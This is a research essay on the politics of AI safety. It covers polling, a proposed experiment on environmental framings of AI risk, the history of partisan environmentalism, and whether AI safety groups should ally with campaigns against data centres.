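The table does not establish a surge after the break-in, because the polls asked different questions. It is much easier to be concerned about something than to think it likely, and voters who can name as many issues as they like will name more than voters limited to two. In October, AI still came well behind health care (69%) and the war with Iran (64%). People in Seismic's five-country survey of June 2025 also ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment.

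One comparison over time does use matching figures. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% now, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The two groups were about equally concerned in 2023 but are now 17 points apart. On AI risks in general, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called them very serious. Felix de Simone wants to avoid a split along party lines, but it may already be too late.

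### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment seems to have compared precaution, red lines and duties to future generations as messages about AI. None of the three was among Seismic's six themes, and neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Battiston and colleagues included them.

A few results come close to testing environmental framings of AI risk. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented AI policies with randomly varied features. People chose policies that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than policies that put innovation first. The preference was in the same direction in all seven countries, but it was not statistically significant in China. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% of likely American voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the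 most powerful systems, a requirement similar to a red line against AI that resists shutdown.

Both results suggest that the public likes the policies that precaution and red lines would produce. They don't show whether either framing persuades people who didn't already agree, because the researchers varied the policies and not the arguments for them.

An experiment could fill the gap with six groups, or arms. The first would read about something unrelated. The other five would read the same short description of advanced AI and the same proposal, say a ban on building superintelligence until independent scientists are satisfied that people can control it. One of those five would read nothing more. The other four would each get one extra paragraph:

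- **Precaution:** a company that wants to build such a system should first have to show that it is safe.
- **Red lines:** some kinds of AI, such as systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown, are too dangerous for anyone to build.
- **People not yet born:** those who will live in the next century have no vote on this risk.
- **A living child:** a child the reader knows will have to live with the result.

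Emphasis frames usually add information as well as changing the emphasis. Giving every participant the same facts and proposal would reduce this problem. Testing messages about unborn people separately from messages about a living child would show which of the two has an effect, something the climate letters could not do. Each framing would need at least three wordings, so that one poorly worded message would not make the whole framing look ineffective.

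The main outcome would be support for the ban on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers should also offer people a chance to write to their representative, and deliver the letters. Two weeks later, without mentioning AI, they should ask everyone to name the country's most important problems, to see whether any framing made people more likely to name AI.

The number of people needed in each arm is roughly

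n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the answers and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The two constants give a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real effect. If σ is 25 points, a plausible spread for such a scale, and δ is 2 points, n is 2,450. Six arms would need 14,700 people.

Comparing four framings with the plain facts creates four chances of a false positive. A standard correction for this raises the required sample to about 3,500 people per arm, or 21,000 in all. If the researchers also asked participants for their views a week beforehand, and those answers had a correlation of 0.7 with the later ones, they would need about 10,700 people, almost exactly as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

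Effects on actions and salience are harder to measure. If about half of participants would write a letter anyway, detecting a rise of 2 percentage points takes 9,800 people per arm. Detecting a rise from 6% to 8% in the share who name AI unprompted takes only about 2,550 per arm, but those people have to come back after two weeks. In the climate study by Goldwert and colleagues, only a quarter of participants came back. At that rate, researchers would have to start with more than 10,000 people per arm, or over 60,000 altogether, about the size of the 63-country climate study.

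## Does association with environmentalism help or harm AI safety politically?

AI safety and environmentalism compete for public concern, and Americans may come to associate both with the same political party. Campaigners in both movements also now target data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models.

### Rivals for concern

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a Center for AI Safety statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" but did not mention climate change.

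In one survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the CAIS statement on AI and 26% disagreed. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities put the same statement to a new sample and asked people to explain their answers. This time 31.2% disagreed. Of those, 36% said other priorities mattered more, and they often named climate change. "The change in environment will make us extinct way way sooner," one wrote. Younger people who disagreed cited other priorities more often than older ones (43.3% against 27.8%).

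The 36% is a share of the objectors, or about 11% of everyone surveyed, and only some of that group mentioned the climate. Nearly a quarter of the objectors didn't believe AI would cause extinction, and over a fifth said it was not a threat yet. Competition with climate change therefore reduced support for the statement, but probably not by much.

The wording may also have provoked the objection, since listing AI beside nuclear war invites readers to compare them. Rethink Priorities warns that such comparisons could cause a backlash, but adds that somebody can reject the comparison and still want governments to act. Everyone in the survey read the same sentence, so the survey can't show how people would have responded to a different list. Adding climate change might have won over some young objectors, but it might also have put off Republicans, who had no partisan reason to object to the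 mention of pandemics and nuclear war.

Critics of AI safety complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, including environmental ones. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no consistent sign of this in individuals. In the first experiment, people who read headlines about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing present harms too, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. The effect was smaller in the third experiment and no longer significant after correction. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants how important other social issues were, but their article focuses on AI's risks and benefits, so it doesn't settle whether fear of AI crowds out fear of climate change.

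A newer review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), accepts that these results count against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but leaves open what happens to political agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

One version of the institutional argument holds that talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, and that this attracts investment, which distracts from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step. ChatGPT's success could explain both the investment and the alarm, and companies have reason to worry about immediate harms because those harms damage their brands. These points weaken this version of the argument, but finding out whether attention has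 shifted away from present harms would still require counting grants, hearings and regulators' staff.

### How American environmentalism became partisan

In the 1980s, American conservatives supported some ambitious environmental policies. President Reagan called the Montreal Protocol "a monumental achievement", and the Senate ratified it unanimously. In AI Impacts' *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship*, Jeffrey Heninger uses this record to argue that belief in small government did not force Republicans to turn against environmentalism. Heninger attributes the partisan split to particular people's choices, above all about whom to work with.

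The central figure is Al Gore, who had studied under the climate scientist Roger Revelle. As a congressman, Gore led hearings against Reagan's cuts to climate research. Environmentalists and climate scientists allied with him and, on Heninger's account, did not seriously try to find an equally promising Republican. In 1992 Bill Clinton chose Gore as his running mate, and environmental groups endorsed them.

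The following year the Clinton administration proposed a tax on energy, measured in British thermal units (BTUs). It was badly designed as a climate policy because it taxed energy rather than carbon. Solar and wind power were exempt, but nuclear and hydroelectric power were not, although they also emit very little carbon dioxide. The administration granted exemptions to win votes, which encouraged more industries to ask for them, and it settled for a much weaker tax on petrol. In 1994 Republicans won the House of Representatives for the first time in 40 years. Heninger counts the energy tax as one of several reasons they won, alongside a fight over gun control and Newt Gingrich's decision to run a national campaign.

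The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did more damage. Before the talks, the Senate voted unanimously to oppose any treaty that limited rich countries' emissions but not poorer countries'. Gore flew to Kyoto to rescue the negotiations, and they produced that kind of treaty. Clinton signed it but never sent it to the Senate. Surveys from before and after the debate found no change in the overall share of Americans who wanted action, but strong Democrats had moved towards the administration's position and strong Republicans away from it.

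In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, Heninger also describes two slower changes. Early campaigners fought over local issues such as smog in Los Angeles and proposed dams in the Grand Canyon, and local fights often produce alliances across party lines. From the late 1980s, campaigners focused more on climate change, a global issue on which national parties could easily take sides. Environmental groups also took up liberal positions on other subjects, so a narrower range of people could agree with them on everything.

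### Did the movement cause the split?

The political scientist David Karol dates the division much earlier. His *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues* (2018) uses the League of Conservation Voters' ratings of members of Congress. Democrats already scored higher on average in the first ratings, for 1969–70, and party affiliation has mattered more and more since the late 1970s. The League endorsed Jimmy Carter in 1980, and the Sierra Club joined it in endorsing Walter Mondale in 1984, eight years before Clinton picked Gore. The Sierra Club's endorsement is hard to reconcile with Heninger's description of it as a group that had mostly stayed out of party politics until 1992.

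Karol's account also suggests that environmentalists allied with Democrats partly because a leading Republican already opposed them. He writes that the League made its 1980 endorsement because it felt threatened by Reagan, who had sided with a pro-development revolt in the western states.

One possible explanation is that the parties came to represent different places. The table gives Karol's figures for members of Congress and their constituencies.

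| | 1971–72 | 2015–16 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and mining jobs, Republican constituencies | 0.27% | 0.74% |
| Energy and mining jobs, Democratic constituencies | 0.40% | 0.24% |
| Southerners among Republicans in Congress | 16.2% | 44.6% |
| Southerners among Democrats in Congress | 35.2% | 17.4% |

To test this, Karol looked at states with one senator from each party. Two such senators answer to the same voters and the same local industries, so if geography explained the split, they should have voted more alike than other senators. But the gap between them was about as wide as in the Senate as a whole.

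Karol therefore looks to each party's donors and activists. In 1990 oil and gas producers gave 62% of their donations to Republicans, and coal companies gave 59%. Democrats controlled both houses of Congress at the time, and commercial banks split theirs almost evenly between the parties. The oil, gas and coal industries later moved much further towards the Republicans.

*A review of "Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?"*, a critical response to Heninger, suggests that the split was unavoidable. On this theory, environmentalists and fossil fuel companies had incompatible interests, and each was powerful enough to win over a party. The fight came in the 1990s because politicians then proposed policies that would seriously cut the companies' profits. The reviewer found little evidence that environmentalists had neglected Republicans, and doubted that they could have "magicked up a Republican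 Al Gore". Later events support that doubt. John McCain co-sponsored a national emissions trading bill and Arnold Schwarzenegger introduced a trading system in California, but their party kept moving away from them.

Heninger replies to explanations of this kind by citing countries such as France and South Korea, where politics is highly partisan but environmentalism isn't. But neither country produces much oil, gas or coal, so the industry theory would also predict that environmentalism isn't partisan there. Australia, a major coal exporter, has had bitter party fights over carbon pricing. Britain is a better example for Heninger because it had North Sea oil and decades of Conservative support for climate policy, although in 2025 the party's leader promised to repeal the Climate Change Act.

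Research on public opinion gives more support to Heninger's emphasis on Gore. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) combined nearly 200 polls from 1986 to 2014 with an analysis of news coverage, and found that messages from party leaders, especially Democrats, were associated with growing scepticism about climate change among Republicans. An experiment with 3,000 Americans gave further evidence that the messages were a cause. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change but had no influence on their views of evolution. This suggests that many conservatives learned their doubts about climate change from politicians and commentators.

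The environmental movement's choice of messengers probably hardened opinion among Republican voters, while industry money and party strategy explain more of the split in Congress. Karol (2019) argues in *Red, Green, and Blue* that interest groups change parties, and parties also change the groups that join them. AI safety advocates have some control over who their allies are, but if the industry explanation is right, a party split may come anyway once a law threatens AI companies' profits.

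### The party pattern on AI

Some of that split is already visible. In YouGov's polls, liberals have grown much more worried about AI ending humanity, while conservatives' level of worry has barely changed. After Kyoto, by contrast, strong Republicans turned against climate policy while strong Democrats rallied to it. The AI polls don't show the backlash that Merkley and Stecula describe.

Politicians are less clearly divided than voters. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a federal bill. Leicht credits public opposition that reached the senators through Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, both on the populist right. Republicans must therefore choose between these voters and investors who want fewer rules, which makes the party's position on AI less settled than its position on oil.

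The AI industry hasn't clearly favored one party with its money either. Leading the Future, the network of pro-AI political groups, judges candidates by their stance on AI, not their party. It has reported raising more than $75 million and claims $140 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. If AI companies moved most of their donations to Republicans, as the oil companies did, Karol's research suggests the gap in Congress would probably widen.

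The boldest federal proposals already come from the left. Bernie Sanders introduced a bill with Greg Casar to ban superintelligence and another with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to place a moratorium on data centres. Republican voters may judge both bills by their sponsors, as Merkley and Stecula found on climate. The superintelligence bill's broad definition also risks repeating the mistake of the energy tax. AI Impacts warns against losing a fight over a flawed bill and gives higher priority to finding allies in both parties.

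None of this shows that an association with environmentalism caused the party gap on AI. President Trump's support for the industry could have produced the gap on its own. Opponents can also create the association themselves, as Marc Andreessen did when he listed both sustainability and existential risk as enemies. A researcher could isolate the association's effect by describing the same AI safety bill to all participants, telling only some of them that an environmental group supports it, and comparing how each party's voters react with and without that information.

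### The fight over data centres

Environmental groups have mostly opposed data centres because of their resource use and emissions. In December 2025, more than 230 groups, including Food & Water Watch, Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace, asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centres, citing electricity bills, water and the climate. European campaigners have protested under the slogan "stop dirty data centers" (Hale, 2026, *Europe-wide protests call to 'stop dirty data centers' following mounting opposition*).

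Fights over data centres have been good for the climate movement. *Climate activists take on a new foe* (Yoder, 2026) describes activists finding new energy in these fights while national climate policy stalls. In *The data center fight is going global* (Rogers, 2026), Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab goes further and sees them as a new direction for climate action. She counts the Dutch town of Zeewolde among the clearest victories. Meta gave up its plan for a huge data centre there in 2022, after local voters and national politicians turned against it.

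American opponents of data centres began winning votes this year. In April, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved the country's first referendum against data centres by roughly two to one, according to *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026). The measure restricts only future projects, not the one the city already had, which Trump supported. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, describes the measure as requiring voter approval for tax incentives.

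Results have varied by state. New York passed a statewide moratorium. In *The data center backlash that's uniting America*, Engelfried (2026) takes this as a sign of how fast the movement is growing in both Democratic and Republican areas. Maine's governor vetoed a similar bill. South Dakota now lets local governments regulate or ban data centres.

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and opponents of data centres won all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four Ohio communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five banned them outright. All seven votes in Illinois went against development, though some were only advisory. One Wisconsin community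 will now require voters to approve any development costing more than $450 million.

Communities where opponents had organised were more likely to hold a vote, so the results overstate how hostile the whole country is to data centres. But a Bowling Green State University poll the month before found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new ones, so opposition in Ohio extends well beyond the places that voted.

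Heninger's point about local issues fits this record. *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, a conservative magazine, endorses the moratorium proposed by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez and quotes a comedian who called opposition to the projects "the most bipartisan issue since beer". Electricity bills and generator noise haven't become partisan issues the way climate change has.

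National politicians could still make opposition to data centres partisan. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, won an Ohio Senate seat in November after making data centres central to his campaign and calling his Republican opponent "the face of data centers". By August, Trump was defending the industry, according to *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026).

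AI safety groups have joined some of this opposition to data centres, mainly in London. PauseAI marched there in February with Pull the Plug. A photograph in Rogers's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally* (2026) shows Pull the Plug supporters demonstrating against both unregulated AI and data centres. AI safety groups did not play a prominent role in the American ballot campaigns, if they took part at all. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) connects the results to anger over pollution and utility costs, and to a fight that Black environmental organisers had led for years.

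### Does environmental worry spread to AI in general?

An experiment by Brodeur and colleagues offers some evidence that it can. Some participants read a text saying that AI's energy use rivals that of whole countries, others read that AI can save energy, and a control group read neither. Participants then rated AI's effects on a scale from −100 to 100.

The negative text lowered ratings of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points. It also lowered ratings of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points, even though it was about energy. This second drop is about 5% of the scale, close to what Hoes and Gilardi found for headlines about extinction, though the questions were different. People's expectations for their own lives and work fell by less, and those results depended on how the researchers analysed the data.

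People seem to put very different kinds of AI in one category. Those who read about AI making buildings more efficient became more willing to pay for a chatbot. If bad news about one kind of AI also affects how people see other kinds, somebody who first hears about AI through a dispute over a local substation may become more likely to believe other warnings about it.

The evidence on policy is weaker. The negative text raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points, from an average of about 42 in the control group. Support was 4.2 points lower than in the control group among participants who read the positive text, but that difference could be chance. Brodeur and colleagues did not ask about safety testing or a ban on dangerous systems. Participants also answered straight after reading, without hearing a reply from an AI company.

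### The case for a broad coalition

Rogers thinks AI safety advocates can learn from the variety of methods climate campaigners use. Some try to change public thinking on a large scale, while others run local campaigns, elect candidates or pressure companies as shareholders. Rogers told Transformer that they have stayed a recognisable movement because they share the goal of slowing and reversing warming. They have also made a global danger tangible by connecting it to immediate harms such as traffic pollution.

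Rogers is not sure that people worried about AI could agree on a comparable goal. Striking screenwriters, neighbours of a data centre and researchers who study loss of control want different things. She suggests that the groups meet regularly to look for a goal they share. PauseAI US welcomes people whatever their reason for worrying about AI, as long as they support its proposed solutions.

The most practical argument for a coalition is that AI safety has too few supporters of its own. In March, a protest against the AI race in San Francisco drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, argues that AI safety cannot match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with groups that have their own reasons to fight. McCoy thinks Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that whoever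 has organised by then will shape the law. Opponents of data centres have already organised. A survey by Trippenbach and colleagues also supports building a coalition, since people responded better to messages about jobs and children than to messages about extinction.

John Sherman, who runs an AI risk group called GuardRail Now, wants advocates to approach parents, workers and people living near data centres, and to treat their concerns as "side roads" to the larger danger. But environmentalists may not want the alliance, because many distrust a field whose members helped found the companies they are fighting. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, offered an analogy in a survey of AI safety experts: if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, outsiders might suspect that something had gone wrong.

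### The case against

Leicht thinks a popular AI safety movement would soon stop being about AI safety. To recruit enough people, its leaders would have to appeal to fears about jobs, inequality, technology companies and the environment. Those causes are easier to explain and campaign on, so they would gradually take over. The sign-up page for December's march in London, which listed a climate bloc but didn't mention extinction, shows how this could happen, although Pull the Plug had never been purely an AI safety group.

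AI safety also lacks a public measure of success that could keep a broad movement focused on its goal. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everybody can see whether fewer people are dying, and climate campaigners can track temperatures and emissions. Nobody can show the public that the risk of extinction from AI fell last year, so members may judge progress by what they can see, such as a cancelled building project.

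Leicht also worries about authenticity. Senators took the opposition to the ban on state AI laws seriously because they believed it was spontaneous. If wealthy AI safety donors had paid to organise it, the bill's supporters could have dismissed it as fake. The same charge could damage local campaigns against data centres, which have more to lose than to gain from such funding.

Extreme allies are a risk too. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the wording. Research on environmental protest suggests that radicals can help moderates if the public sees the two as clearly separate, but Leicht doubts that the public would make that distinction in such a young field. Transformer replies that decades of warnings about climate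 catastrophe have not led to the violence against oil executives that one might have expected.

The dispute over water, which worries the former climate activist Minh Nguyen, shows that allies can disagree about facts as well as priorities. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres of water in 2023, roughly half a litre a day for each American. The power stations that supplied them used about 12 times as much. These amounts are small nationally, and use has probably grown since, but one large site can strain the supply in a dry county. An AI safety group may lose credibility with officials if it repeats claims of a national water crisis, but it will lose its allies if it dismisses local worries.

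Leicht prefers several narrow groups modelled on Encode, each speaking for people with a particular interest. These groups can take the same side on a bill without agreeing about extinction, as opponents of the ban on state laws did. This approach seems to suit disputes over data centres better than a merged movement would. Neighbours could keep their own demands, and AI safety groups could support measures that served both, without defending every claim about water. Heninger similarly advises that local partnerships are useful as long as none comes to define the movement.

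### Slowing construction and winning safety rules

Opposition to data centres might help AI safety by making it harder to build powerful AI, or by winning support for rules on dangerous systems. Evidence for one effect is not evidence for the other.

Levy reports that local opposition has disrupted the construction plans of some of the world's richest companies, but they may not be building less in total. A company that loses a vote in Ohio can apply in Harwood or go abroad. To measure a slowdown, researchers would have to count the capacity that opponents delayed or stopped, then subtract what companies built elsewhere as a result.

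Even a real slowdown might not delay dangerous AI for long. Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every eight months. If that continues, a developer that lost 10% of its training compute would make up the difference in about five weeks, and one that lost half would need eight months. Eight months could matter a great deal if researchers used the time to improve safety, but local bans don't ensure that they would.

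Brodeur and colleagues' experiment gives some reason for hope about support for rules, but nobody seems to have tested directly whether campaigns over data centres increase that support. Pollsters could ask people in towns that voted on data centres, and in similar towns that didn't, whether governments should test AI models before release. If the campaigns widened people's concern, support should have risen more in the towns that voted.

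The voters Trapnell describes worried about water, electricity, noise, land and pressure on local grids. A company could address all of these concerns by paying for its own clean power, recycling its cooling water and building far from houses, and still use the site to train a model that nobody knew how to control. Sanders's moratorium is meant to prevent this by making construction wait for a law on AI itself, a condition missing from the local measures Trapnell describes.
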